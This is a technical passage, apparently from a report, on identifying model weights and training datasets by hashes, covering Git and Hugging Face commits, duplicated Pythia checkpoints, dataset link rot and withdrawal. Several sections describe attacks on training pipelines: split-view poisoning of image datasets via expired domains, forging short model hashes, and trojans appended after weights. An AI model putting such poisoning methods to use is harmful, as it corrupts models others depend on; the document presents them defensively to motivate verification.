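A SWHID, such as swh:1:cnt:…, has four parts separated by colons: the scheme's name ("swh"), its version ("1"), a code for the type of object ("cnt" for the contents of a file) and a 40-digit hash. Other codes stand for a directory, a commit, a release and a snapshot, which covers all the branches of a repository at one moment. The SWHID Working Group notes that the scheme needs no central registry. Software Heritage's *One Year of SWHID as the ISO/IEC 18670 International Standard* (2026) reports implementations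 in Rust, Python and Go, and a public test suite to keep their results the same.

SWHIDs suit the code used to train a model, because Software Heritage may hold a copy that readers can look up. A snapshot identifier could also be useful for a repository that keeps each checkpoint on its own branch, since it would fix all the checkpoints at once.

SWHIDs have two weaknesses for model files. Version 1 calculates hashes as Git does, with SHA-1, so the Working Group's description of them as "tamper-proof" is too strong when the publisher is suspected of tampering. Git repositories also usually hold a small placeholder for each large file, so calculating a directory's SWHID before downloading the weights gives a different result from calculating it afterwards, even for the same release.

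### What a hub commit covers

A commit on Hugging Face covers the weights indirectly. A real example comes from Pythia, a family of language models that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published for the study of training. Commit 2a259cd added a weight file, model.safetensors, to the repository for Pythia-2.8B. Four steps lead from the commit to the weights:

1. The commit hash covers the previous commit (d37e168), the author, date and message, and the hash of the top directory.
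2. The directory's hash covers a list of file names, each with the hash of that file as Git stores it.
3. For model.safetensors, Git stores only a pointer file of three lines. They give the pointer format's version, a SHA-256 that begins ab496f1c, and a size of 5,684,693,096 bytes.
4. That SHA-256 identifies the weight file, which the hub keeps in separate storage.

If one bit of the weights changed, the SHA-256 in the pointer would have to change, and so would the hashes of the pointer, the directory and the commit.

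Git uses SHA-1 to hash the commit, the directory, the pointer and any small files stored directly. In EleutherAI's *pythia-2.8b* file list, the small files include a 571-byte configuration file and a 2.11-megabyte tokenizer. A publisher able to create SHA-1 collisions could in theory prepare two tokenizers that match the same commit. The known attacks leave recognizable traces, which current versions of Git look for, and they need blocks of random-looking bytes that are hard to hide in a text file. The risk is therefore low, and an auditor can remove it by also recording the SHA-256 of each small file, which takes a fraction of a second.

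Git adds the word "blob", the file's length and a zero byte to the start of a small file before computing its SHA-1 hash, so an auditor who runs a SHA-1 program on the file alone will get a different result from Git's record. *PDE-OBS* (2026), a benchmark for models of physical systems, checked its published copies using SHA-256 for large objects and Git's own identifiers for the rest. All 6,477 files in its model deposit and 20,167 dataset files matched.

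A commit hash depends on the commit's author, date and history as well as its files, so two repositories with identical files normally have different commit hashes. Matching full hashes are good evidence that the files match, but different hashes don't show whether the files differ.

A commit may also contain the same model in two file formats. Pythia-2.8B's main branch has a safetensors file and a PyTorch file (pytorch_model.bin), each 5.68 gigabytes. The commit fixes the contents of both but does not guarantee that they hold the same weights. Which one a user runs depends on the loading software.

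### Storage in chunks

Hugging Face now stores large files with a system called Xet, which splits each file into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and keeps only one copy of each distinct chunk. At that size, the Pythia file would have about 87,000 chunks.

Xet splits a file into chunks by moving a small window along it and cutting wherever the bytes in the window produce a certain pattern. If it cut at fixed distances, inserting one byte at the start of the file would shift the contents of every later chunk. With Xet's method, an insertion changes the nearby chunks, but later cuts fall in the same places relative to the content. A publisher who edits only a file's header therefore has to upload only a few new chunks.

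Xet calculates a hash for each chunk and combines these hashes in a tree to get a hash for the file. The hub displays both this Xet hash and the file's SHA-256. Both have 64 hexadecimal digits, but their values differ, so an auditor who compares one with the other will wrongly conclude that someone has altered the file. The SHA-256 is the one to record, because anyone can recalculate it with ordinary software.

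### Why the same weights can have many hashes

A file hash covers every byte, including bytes that have no effect on the weights. As Bin Adil and Aamir explain, each safetensors file begins with a header that gives the name, number format, shape and position of every tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix). The header can also hold free text, and correcting a spelling mistake there changes the file's hash without changing any weights.

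Splitting the weights into several files, or shards, gives each shard its own hash, different from the original file's. Converting a PyTorch .bin file to safetensors also changes everything in the file except the numbers. A .bin file includes instructions for rebuilding the tensors, and these can run code when the model loads, while a safetensors file contains only the header and the data.

EleutherAI's model card describes the "main" and "step143000" branches of Pythia-70M-deduped, the smallest original Pythia model, as exactly the same model. Pythia Paths, a set of notes on the Pythia models, reports that the .bin files on the two branches have the same hash but the safetensors files don't, and suggests later conversion or metadata changes as a possible cause. The matching .bin files show that the branches hold at least one common set of weights, which comparing only the safetensors files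 would have missed.

Removing training information from a checkpoint also changes its hash. Before publishing its checkpoints, the PDE-OBS project removed the optimizer state, the state of the random number generator and details that identified people. Its manifest therefore lists the hash of each original checkpoint beside that of the published one. Readers have to trust this mapping unless they can also get the original.

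Converting 16-bit weights to 32 bits loses no information, but it doubles the file size and changes the hash. Converting 32-bit weights to 16 bits discards information, as quantization does. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of classifiers that read a model's internal state, identified a 4-bit model by its file hash but could not establish that the model came from the same revision as the 16-bit model it was compared with. The study therefore could not attribute differences between the two to quantization alone.

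### Hashing the tensors instead

One solution is to hash the tensors themselves in a fixed order and format. The software sorts the tensors by name, then hashes each one's name, shape, number format and values, with the values always written in the same byte order. It then hashes the resulting list of hashes. The table compares this tensor hash with ordinary file hashes.

| Change | File hashes | Tensor hash |
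|---|---|---|
| Editing text in a safetensors header | Change | Stays the same |
| Splitting one file into shards | Change | Stays the same |
| Converting .bin to safetensors with the same tensor names | Change | Stays the same |
| Removing the optimizer state | Change | Stays the same |
| Converting 16-bit weights to 32 bits | Change | Changes, unless the method first converts everything to 32 bits |
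| Quantizing the weights | Change | Changes |
| Renaming tensors or reordering their rows | Change | Changes |
| Attaching a trojan after the end of the weights | Change | Stays the same |

The last row shows why a tensor hash can't replace file hashes. The Mir2k models, which had a trojan attached after the weights, would have had the same tensor hashes as clean copies. File hashes are the right check before running a model, and tensor hashes are better for checking whether two releases contain the same model.

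Tensor hashes also require agreement on what to hash and how, and no single method is in wide use. For example, Pythia-2.8B's safetensors file is more than 100 megabytes larger than its 2.78 billion parameters need at 16 bits each. The extra data is probably fixed attention masks, which older software saved with the weights. Two auditors will get different tensor hashes if only one includes such data. A publisher should therefore release the hashing program along with the hash.

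### Short hashes in the Stable Diffusion community

People who share Stable Diffusion models have used short hashes for years, and their faults show what to avoid. The earliest, AutoV1, comes from a popular web interface by the developer AUTOMATIC1111. It computes the SHA-256 of 64 kibibytes (65,536 bytes), starting one mebibyte into the file, and keeps the first eight hexadecimal digits (32 bits). AutoV2 hashes the whole file and keeps ten digits (40 bits).

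Cutting a hash short makes accidental matches more likely. If *b* bits remain and the values are random, the chance that at least two files share a hash reaches 50% at about

*k* ≈ 1.18 × √(2ᵇ) files.

The probability that at least two files share a hash by chance reaches 50% at about 77,000 files for AutoV1 (1.18 × 65,536), about 1.2 million for AutoV2 and about 4 × 10³⁸ for the full SHA-256.

These figures are for a match between any two files in a collection, which matters to a site that uses the hash as an index. The risk is smaller for an auditor looking up one particular file. Among a million unrelated files with random 32-bit hashes, the chance that at least one shares the hash of the auditor's file is about 1 in 4,300.

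Short hashes are suitable as labels but not as evidence of a file's contents, because an attacker can deliberately create a file that matches one. Matching 32 bits takes about 4.3 billion attempts, and matching 40 takes about 1.1 trillion. The attacker can vary just a few weights at the end of the file, so each attempt requires hashing only that part. A modern graphics card can calculate billions of SHA-256 hashes a second, so it can match even an AutoV2 hash in minutes.

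AutoV1's worse fault is that it reads only 64 kibibytes of the file, about 0.0016% of a 4-gigabyte model. Someone could replace the rest without changing the hash, and would need no computation to do it. Keeping all 256 bits would not help, because the changed bytes never enter the calculation. Honest users are affected too, because a fine-tuned model gets the same hash as the original if fine-tuning leaves those 64 kibibytes unchanged. The 77,000 figure is therefore optimistic for AutoV1, since it assumes that different models give unrelated values.

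AutoV3 hashes only the data after the safetensors header, so the hash stays the same when someone edits a title or training notes in the header. This is convenient for adapters, whose makers often store such notes there. But the header also determines which bytes belong to which tensor. If someone swapped the names of two layers of the same shape, the model would behave differently but its AutoV3 hash would not change. A tensor hash avoids this problem because it includes the names and shapes. The AutoV3 hash does change if the publisher splits the file or stores the tensors in another order, even though the weights are the same.

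### The duplicated Pythia-2.8B checkpoints

Hashes also help find accidental errors, as happened with Pythia-2.8B. EleutherAI trained two versions of each original Pythia model, one on the Pile, a large collection of text, and one on the Pile with duplicate documents removed ("deduplicated"). For each version it published 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Researchers use these checkpoints to study how abilities develop during training, so each label has to lead to the right weights.

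For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, many did not. Li (2026) found this in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* while looking for a sound checkpoint from which to start a retraining test of the model's data. EleutherAI had published five generations of the model, each in a standard and a deduplicated version.

| Generation | Standard repository | Standard version | Deduplicated version |
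|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pythia-2.7b | No fault noticed | No fault noticed |
| 2 | pythia-2.8b-v0 | Identical to generation 1 | Identical to generation 1 |
| 3 | neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b | Every checkpoint is a copy of the final one from generations 1 and 2 | Same fault |
| 4 | neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-v1 | Every checkpoint is the same, and almost identical to the final deduplicated one | No duplication found |
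| 5 | pythia-2.8b | In the .bin and single safetensors files, the same fault as generation 4. In the sharded safetensors files, each checkpoint is a copy of the deduplicated one at the same step | No duplication found |

The consequences depended on the file format. A researcher who studied the standard model of generation 5 using its .bin files would have found that it did not change at all during training. A researcher who used the shards would have seen normal development, but it would have been that of the deduplicated model. If they had then compared the two versions, they would have found no difference and might have concluded that removing duplicates has no effect.

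*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examines when information inside a model becomes readable and when it begins to affect the output, using six sizes of Pythia at eight checkpoints each. Before using any weights, Xun's software hashed the contents of each checkpoint and required all hashes within a series to be different. The Pythia-2.8B series failed because at least two of its checkpoints had the same hash. Xun set the series aside before producing any results that would count towards the study's conclusions, switched to a revision that passed, and replaced the affected manifests. Xun points out that checking file sizes or loading the weights would not have revealed the fault, because a copy of the wrong checkpoint has the right size and loads normally.

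Unlike Li, Xun calls the safetensors and .bin files byte-for-byte copies of each other, which is impossible for files in two different formats. Li's account, in which both formats have the same fault, is more plausible. Xun also cites another user's March 2026 report that the checkpoints from step 0 to step 6,300 were the same. EleutherAI published no checkpoint at step 6,300, so the number may be a mistake for 63,000.

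### Which check finds which fault

Requiring every checkpoint in a series to have a different hash finds any checkpoint that appears twice under different labels. This check would have found the faults in generations 3 and 4 and in the .bin and single safetensors files of generation 5. It would have missed the fault in generation 5's shards, where the checkpoints differ from one another but belong to another model. If Xun had downloaded only the shards, the series would have passed.

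Finding the fault in the shards requires comparing each standard checkpoint with the deduplicated one at the same step. A match is suspicious because different training data should produce different weights. File hashes are enough if the copies are exact, but if a conversion has changed the headers, as may have happened with Pythia-70M-deduped, only tensor hashes will match. File hashes have the same weakness within a series, where two copies of one checkpoint would appear different if their headers differed.

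Hashes of either kind can show that all the generation 4 checkpoints are the same, but not which model they came from, because they match no published checkpoint exactly. Li measured the cosine similarity between the parameters, where 1 again means the same direction. The repeated checkpoint scored above 0.99 against the final deduplicated model. The standard and deduplicated models of generation 2, which EleutherAI trained separately, scored about 0.45 against each other.

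| Fault | Different hashes within the series | Hashes compared across series | Parameter similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint repeated under many labels | Finds it | Identifies the source if the copy is exact | Finds it |
| Each checkpoint copied from another model at the same step | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Checkpoints nearly identical to another model's | Misses it, unless they also repeat | Misses it | Finds it |
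| Two checkpoints with their labels swapped | Misses it | Misses it, unless a correct copy exists | May find it, if neighbouring checkpoints are normally more alike than distant ones |

A similarity score has to be compared with scores from the same stage of training. Li also compared the standard and deduplicated models of generation 2, which scored 0.993 at step 1,000 and 0.476 at step 16,000, although neither is a copy of the other. A rule that treated every score above 0.99 as a copy would therefore have wrongly flagged them at step 1,000.

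The hash checks need so little data that a publisher can run them before every release. Downloading all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B in one format would transfer about 875 gigabytes. But each pointer file is only about 135 bytes and contains the SHA-256 of its weights, so a script can check for exact duplicates by reading roughly 21 kilobytes. This relies on the hub's recorded hashes, which is reasonable when looking for accidental duplicates. Measuring parameter similarity requires at least samples of the weights.

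### EleutherAI's repair

Li added a postscript saying that EleutherAI was fixing the corrupt files. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (October 2026) later examined the repository and found the repair still incomplete. It too required a different hash for every label. The checkpoints labelled step 54,000 to step 64,000 all contained the weights of the final step, 143,000, in both formats. One outdated safetensors file also appeared under 77 labels, half of the total.

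By then, most of the repeated .bin files that Li described were gone, which suggests that EleutherAI had replaced many of them. To work around the two remaining faults, the study used step 65,000 in place of step 64,000 and read step 32,000 from its .bin file. It reported both faults to EleutherAI. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) notes a checkpoint defect in another Pythia model, Pythia-1B, which may also need attention.

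A repair also makes older research harder to interpret. The label "step32000" may now lead to different weights from those a researcher downloaded in 2025, so a paper that gives only the label doesn't show whether the fault affected its results.

EleutherAI's correction of two smaller models shows how much a recorded commit helps. Until late February 2026, according to Pythia Paths, the repositories pythia-14m and pythia-31m held models that EleutherAI had trained on the deduplicated Pile. EleutherAI then moved them to new names ending in "-deduped" and put the standard models under the old names. The earlier naming affected PolyPythias, a study of how much models vary when training starts from different random seeds. At both sizes, seed 0 was trained on the deduplicated Pile and seeds 1 to 9 on the standard Pile, so some of the differences the study measured may come from the data.

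Pythia Paths could establish this because the archived evaluation files for seed 0 recorded the exact commit, which is now in the history of the deduplicated repositories. The same check isn't possible with EleutherAI's 27 published evaluation files for Pythia-70M-deduped, because they give a branch name but no commit or hash.

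## Identifying the data a model was trained on

The standard and deduplicated Pythia models have the same design but different training data, so readers can't tell which one a record describes unless it identifies the data. Data is harder to identify than weights because there is usually much more of it, other people often own it, and it can change after the developer uses it.

### Five ways to refer to training data

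A publisher can refer to training data in the ways below, listed from weakest to strongest. A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each update of its weights.

| Reference | What an auditor can check | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| A name, such as "the Pile" | What the documentation for that name describes | The version, the filtering and the contents |
| A list of web addresses | Which pages or images the developer meant to use | What each address returned on the day of the download |
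| A dated snapshot (a stored copy of the data as it stood on one date) | The contents, as long as the archive keeps them | Whether the archive has changed its copy since |
| A snapshot with a hash for each item | Whether a copy of an item, from any source, is the one in the snapshot | Which items the model read, how often and in what order |
| The exact sequence of batches | What the model had read by any given checkpoint | Whether the training run really used this sequence |

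Even the last of these is only a statement by the developer, and proving that a run used the stated data takes separate tests.

### Why "the Pile" is too little

EleutherAI's Pile is an 825-gibibyte collection of English text from 22 sources. According to EleutherAI's model card *Pythia-70M*, every Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens (pieces of text), which is just under one pass through the standard Pile but about one and a half passes through the deduplicated version. A document that appears once in each version therefore reached a model trained on the standard version at most once, but had about an even chance of reaching a model trained on the deduplicated version twice. Researchers studying how models memorize text need this information, which the description "trained on the Pile" omits.

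The contents of the Pile have also changed. In August 2023 The Eye, the site that hosted it, removed the Books3 section, a collection of pirated books, after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Copies without Books3 now circulate, so a developer who downloads "the Pile" today may get less text than EleutherAI used.

EleutherAI also publishes "preshuffled" copies of both versions, which contain the tokenized text in the order the Pythia models were trained on it. Each training step used 2,097,152 tokens, or 1,024 sequences of 2,048. To see what a standard model had been trained on by step 1,000, an auditor can take the first 1,024,000 sequences of the standard preshuffled copy. The ordinary Pile can't be used for this because its documents are in a different order.

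The batch size is also part of the reference. In the first release of Pythia, three of the eight model sizes used batches of 4 million tokens, according to EleutherAI's list of changes in the model card. For those models, step 1,000 is twice as far into the data as in the current release. A developer who can't publish the text could still publish the batch size and the hash of each item in training order.

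### How the data behind an address can change

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with a caption for each image. The best known is LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION published in 2022. Users fetch the images themselves, and *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that ten machines can download all 5 billion in a week.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this arrangement. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can register the name and put new images at the old addresses. The list stays the same, but everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's images with the original captions. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer and its later users see different data.

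To estimate the cost, they looked up the domains in ten datasets, found those that had expired and were for sale, and ranked them by images per dollar. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset, or about 40,000 images. The same sum would have bought control of 0.01% of COYO-700M, a similar dataset from a Korean company. The paper is inconsistent about how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy control of. Its text gives 0.02% to 0.79%, while its table, which also covers three newer datasets, gives minimum shares of 0.01% to 0.61%.

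Even the smallest of these shares is more than an attacker needs. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the total) and trained a model on the result. They made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts, and made a safety filter flag a harmless image as obscene in more than 90%.

New datasets are vulnerable too. Collecting the image addresses for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000. People also keep downloading images from old lists of addresses. The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

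The study found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. In Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a Google dataset from 2018, one domain had changed hands and was returning different images, but its new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. The study shows that the attack is cheap and would work, but gives no evidence that it is common.

A dated snapshot prevents later substitution, but it also preserves any errors present on that date. Carlini and colleagues point out that Wikipedia copies articles into its public snapshots in a predictable order, so a vandal can edit an article just before it is copied. Editors may revert the edit within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot. The researchers estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, ignoring obstacles such as bans. A hash would not reveal these edits, because Wikipedia would compute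 it after the vandalism.

### What a hash for each item prevents

Maintainers can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a SHA-256 hash of each image along with its address. The user's software hashes what it downloads and discards anything that doesn't match, so a new owner of the domain can't substitute a different image. The researchers warned the maintainers, who then added image hashes to six of the datasets. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download program.

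An auditor should still check what a dataset's hashes cover. LAION had earlier released a version of LAION-5B with hashes of each address and caption, which stay the same when someone replaces the image. Hashes also protect users only if the download software checks them. Two older face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, have image hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. A hash computed after the dataset was collected gives less protection too, because it matches whatever was at the address when the maintainer computed it, which may not be the original image.

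The main drawback of hashes is that harmless changes also cause mismatches. Websites often resize, crop or recompress their images, which changes the file. Of CC3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A developer who rejected every mismatch would have discarded 62% of the available images, nearly all of them probably harmless. A mismatch therefore shows an auditor that the file has changed, but it is weak evidence of tampering.

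A perceptual hash, which gives similar values for images that look alike, would still match for most of these edited copies. COYO-700M includes one. But an attacker can alter a harmful image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so the hash protects only against accidental changes.

A further problem with text datasets is that developers train on text that software extracts from web pages and PDFs, and this text can differ between extractions even when the source file hasn't changed. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) published an index of 122 million documents from German academic websites, with an identifier computed from each document's extracted text. They downloaded a sample again in August 2026. Of the PDFs still available, 56% were identical to the archived files, but only 36% of those identical files produced the same text. The program that reads text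 from images of the pages doesn't always give the same output. A publisher should hash both the original file and the extracted text, so that an auditor can tell whether the source or the extraction has changed.

### How many links have died

Dead links are much more common than hijacked ones. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) downloaded images from LAION-5B when the dataset was about a year old, and about 10% of the links failed. By April 2026, *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) had tried 372 million addresses from DataComp, a larger list released in 2023, and 23.9% did not return a file.

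The causes of failure affect what an auditor can conclude. Of the DataComp addresses, 6.5% led to a server that refused the request and 6.4% to one that no longer had the file. For another 2.9%, or 10.9 million addresses, the domain name didn't resolve. Some of those domains may have had only a temporary fault, but others may be for sale, and an attacker could buy them to carry out split-view poisoning.

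The losses are greater for older material. Idahl and colleagues could download 75% of web pages from a June 2025 crawl, but only 19% of those from February 2013. Across all 26 crawls, they recovered 36% of pages and 40% of PDFs, and the text matched the original exactly for only 5% and 8%, respectively. Their program skipped documents that websites now bar crawlers from downloading, so some of the missing documents still exist. For comparison, Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) cites a finding that a quarter of web pages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 have disappeared.

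Even a small amount of missing data can matter in a test set. *CountCLIP* (2024), an attempt to repeat an experiment on teaching a model to count, found that at least 30 of the 540 images in the CountBench test were missing. The test's creators still had the files but could not share them under company policy.

Some developers replace dead links with other items, so the same dataset name ends up referring to different data. *Incidents1M* is a list of links to photographs of disasters and accidents. To collect exactly 100,000 photographs, the download program for *Theia* (2026) replaced each dead link with another from the 1.7 million remaining. A team that runs the program a year later will get a different 100,000. To identify the set it used, a team has to publish the hashes of the images it received.

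Whole datasets also disappear. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey of data for testing recommendation software, found no publicly accessible source for 29.8% of datasets. Where it could identify a source, 12.4% of the links were dead.

Storing the data would solve the problem, but copyright often prevents maintainers from distributing what they store. Idahl and colleagues withheld their text because European law is clearer about analysing web pages than about sharing a collection of them. They may give named researchers temporary access to the full text for replication. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) proposes using openly licensed images, which maintainers can store and distribute.

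*Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset of images whose copyright has expired or never applied. If its maintainers have to remove an image, they replace it with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million. This keeps the dataset's size and balance steady, but each replacement changes the dataset, so the result needs its own version number and hashes.

### The Stack v2

The Stack v2, a collection of source code for training language models, uses stronger references than web addresses. It lists Software Heritage identifiers, the hashes behind SWHIDs, for each file and for the repository it came from. BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released it in 2024 with the model StarCoder2. The collection covers more than 3 billion files in over 600 programming and markup languages.

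In 2023, Software Heritage made it a condition that anyone who trains a model on its archive identify the data precisely, for example by publishing the files' SWHIDs, which are hash-based identifiers. An auditor can then check whether a particular file was in the dataset by computing its hash and looking it up in the published list, without needing the archive's copy. To read a listed file, the auditor downloads it from the archive and checks its hash. Software Heritage keeps its own copies, so the references still work if a programmer deletes a project from GitHub.

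The method has gaps. Downloading the files in bulk requires an agreement with Software Heritage and Inria, the French research institute that hosts it. StarCoder2 was also trained on material that has no SWHIDs, such as discussions of software bugs. BigCode masked personal details such as email addresses before training, so some of the training text differs from the archived files. A full record would also include hashes of the processed text.

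BigCode also lets programmers ask to have their code removed from its dataset. Its terms require users to move to the newest version after such removals, but BigCode cannot delete the copies they already hold.

### When data has to be removed

Auditors want training data to remain available, but some of it has to be removed. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse, and LAION took the dataset down. LAION said the dataset "offer[s] only links to content on the public web, with no images". *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that someone who found their medical records through LAION-5B was similarly told that the website hosting the images was responsible. The images are hosted elsewhere, but the list of links still makes them easier to find and leads developers to train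 on them.

In August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B (LAION, 2024). It had compared the dataset with lists of link and image hashes from child-protection organizations, which let it find the links without looking at the images. The Decoder reports that LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had identified, and that 5.5 billion image-caption pairs remain.

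People who hold older copies or derivatives of LAION-5B can compare them with Re-LAION-5B and delete any entries missing from the new version. A malicious user could use the same comparison to find the 2,236 removed links. However, LAION gave the size of its original collection as more than 5.85 billion entries, so the new version appears to be smaller by about 350 million. The removed links can account for almost none of that difference, which makes them hard to pick out. An auditor therefore can't treat Re-LAION-5B as the original minus those links. The record for a model trained on LAION-5B in 2022 still needs the old version's hashes.

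DataComp's main collection, CommonPool, shows how much personal data may need removal. Hong and colleagues estimate from a sample that its 12.8 billion entries include at least 136,000 images of résumés. The collection's download program blurs faces by default, but they estimate that it misses at least 100 million faces. People can search for their own data and ask for its removal, but they must first suspect it is there. Users had already downloaded CommonPool and its subsets 2.2 million times.

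### Copies outlive the original

Withdrawing a dataset does little to stop people using existing copies. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan followed two datasets of people's images that their creators withdrew in April 2019 after criticism over privacy. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of celebrity faces, and DukeMTMC consisted of surveillance video from Duke University's campus. The researchers read a sample of about a fifth of the papers that cited either dataset or its derivatives. Among papers published in 2020, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC. These counts are minimums, since the researchers had no complete list of derivatives and counted only uses in published papers.

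Most of this use was through derivatives. Five datasets with images from MS-Celeb-1M and two with images from DukeMTMC were still available, and the original MS-Celeb-1M was on two public download sites. Twenty code repositories also offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. A search for the original dataset's name would miss a paper that mentions only a derivative.

The withdrawals also removed information that users needed. The MS-Celeb-1M website contained only filler text, and the DukeMTMC URL no longer worked. Microsoft told a journalist that it had taken the data down "because the research challenge is over", which gave users no reason to stop using it. A creator of DukeMTMC apologized for breaking the university's research rules, but not on the dataset's official page.

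The MS-Celeb-1M licence, which allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution, disappeared with the dataset's website. Of the 21 model repositories that Peng and colleagues originally found, only three stated the non-commercial limit. Anyone who downloaded a model from the other 18 had no official page where they could find that limit.

### What to leave in place of withdrawn data

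Peng and colleagues recommend that creators make a withdrawal explicit, keep the licence available and try to show the dataset's status wherever copies or derivatives remain. An auditor needs a few more details to connect an old model to the notice. A useful notice would therefore keep:

- the dataset's name, its DOI and the versions that the withdrawal covers
- the date, who made the decision and the reason, in general terms
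- the licence and the original documentation
- the root hash of each withdrawn version's manifest
- whether people may keep using existing copies and models that trained on them
- any cleaned replacement, with instructions for updating a copy
- known derivatives and a contact address.

The notice should leave out samples of the data and the web addresses of harmful items. Addresses can be sensitive even after the page is gone, because many contain a person's name. Idahl and colleagues warn that such details can identify people on their own.

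The root hash is almost always safe to keep. Someone with a full copy of the data can use it to confirm which version they have, and for a large dataset it reveals nothing useful about any single item. Hashes of individual items need more care.

### When a hash reveals personal data

Anyone who already has a photograph can hash it and look for a match among the withdrawn dataset's hashes, even though nobody can recover a photograph from its SHA-256 hash. If the dataset consisted of photographs of a clinic's patients, a match reveals that the person in the photograph was a patient there.

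Hashing protects short or predictable records less well, because an attacker can hash guesses until one matches. Suppose one item in the lab's data for Clinic-7B is a line with a patient's name, date of birth and diagnosis. An attacker who knows the name and the layout has to try about 36,500 dates and perhaps 1,000 diagnoses, or 36.5 million combinations. A graphics card can hash all of them in well under a second, and the match reveals both the date and the diagnosis. A hash can therefore count as personal data under European data protection law.

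A publisher who expects removals can prevent this from the start by adding a long random number to each item before hashing it:

*h* = SHA-256(*r*, *x*)

Here *x* is the item and *r* is its random number, which the publisher distributes with the item. To remove an item, the publisher deletes *x* and *r* but keeps *h*. Without *r*, an attacker can't test guesses about *x*, because there are too many possible values of *r* to try. The dataset's hash tree stays intact, so auditors can still check every remaining item against the original root. The protection is weaker if people downloaded the item before its removal, since they may have kept *r*.

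Child-protection organizations keep hashes of abuse images so that copies can be recognized. They share lists of these hashes with partners, as they did with LAION, which allows developers to search their own data without the lists being made public.

### How often publishers declare their data

Most model publishers give no reference to their training data. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) examined 52,227 language models in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*. Only 15.6% had any information about training data in their repositories. For 12% the details were in the model card, and 2% linked to the data's source. Many of the models are quantized or fine-tuned versions of a parent model that may document its own data, but readers can trace the data this way only if the record names the parent.

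Research papers are also often vague about the data they use. None of the 38 face and person datasets that Peng and colleagues checked had a DOI or another stable identifier, and five had no name. Only six of 60 papers included information on where to get the data. In 42 of 446 cases, the researchers could not identify which dataset a paper had cited.

Even when publishers name a dataset, the information that accompanies it may be wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators. In the group's 2023 audit, Longpre and colleagues found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and that more than half of the licences they listed were wrong. A company that relies on a listed licence could break the creator's terms without knowing it.

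*Public Domain 12M* cites the group's finding that websites had restricted up to 45% of the content in major datasets. That figure comes from terms of service, which can prohibit a download without blocking it. An auditor rebuilding a dataset from its list of links may therefore need permission even where the links still work.

### Croissant and the EU's summary of training content

Two standard forms of documentation could improve on this. Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. A Croissant file gives the dataset's name, version and licence, lists its files and specifies how to read their columns. Hugging Face and Kaggle automatically generate Croissant files for many of the datasets they host.

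Croissant can identify a dataset exactly, because its entry for a single file has a field for a SHA-256 hash. But it can also describe a group of files by a pattern, such as all names ending in ".parquet", without a hash for each file. The descriptions that Hugging Face generated after the launch treated the whole repository as one file, and their hash field contained a link to a discussion of how to hash a repository. An auditor who finds a Croissant file should therefore check that the hash fields contain real hashes.

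Even a real hash may cover only the list of entries in a dataset, and not the images they refer to. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* released new captions for DataComp and other image collections, with Croissant descriptions but no images. Hashes of the released files can show that a caption is unchanged, but they can't show whether the image at the matching address has changed.

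The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. The summary is public, unlike the documentation form in the Commission's code of practice, and is meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights.

Under the template, providers name the large public datasets they used and link to them where possible. For web data they collected themselves, they describe their crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers describe licensed private data, user data and synthetic data in more general terms, and report the total amount of data only in broad ranges.

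A newspaper could learn from the summary that a provider had crawled its site, but not which articles the provider took. A smaller site outside the top 10% might not appear. The template doesn't include hashes, so an auditor can't use it to check whether two models trained on the same version of a dataset. A provider can make this check possible by publishing the root hash of its data manifest beside the summary, even if the data has to stay private.

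## Recording how datasets, base models and fine-tunes are connected

A dataset's root hash, published beside a model, identifies the data but doesn't show whether the developer trained on it, only tested on it or never used it. A provenance record also has to state which datasets and models were used to make which others, by what process, and who carried it out.

### One lineage written out in PROV

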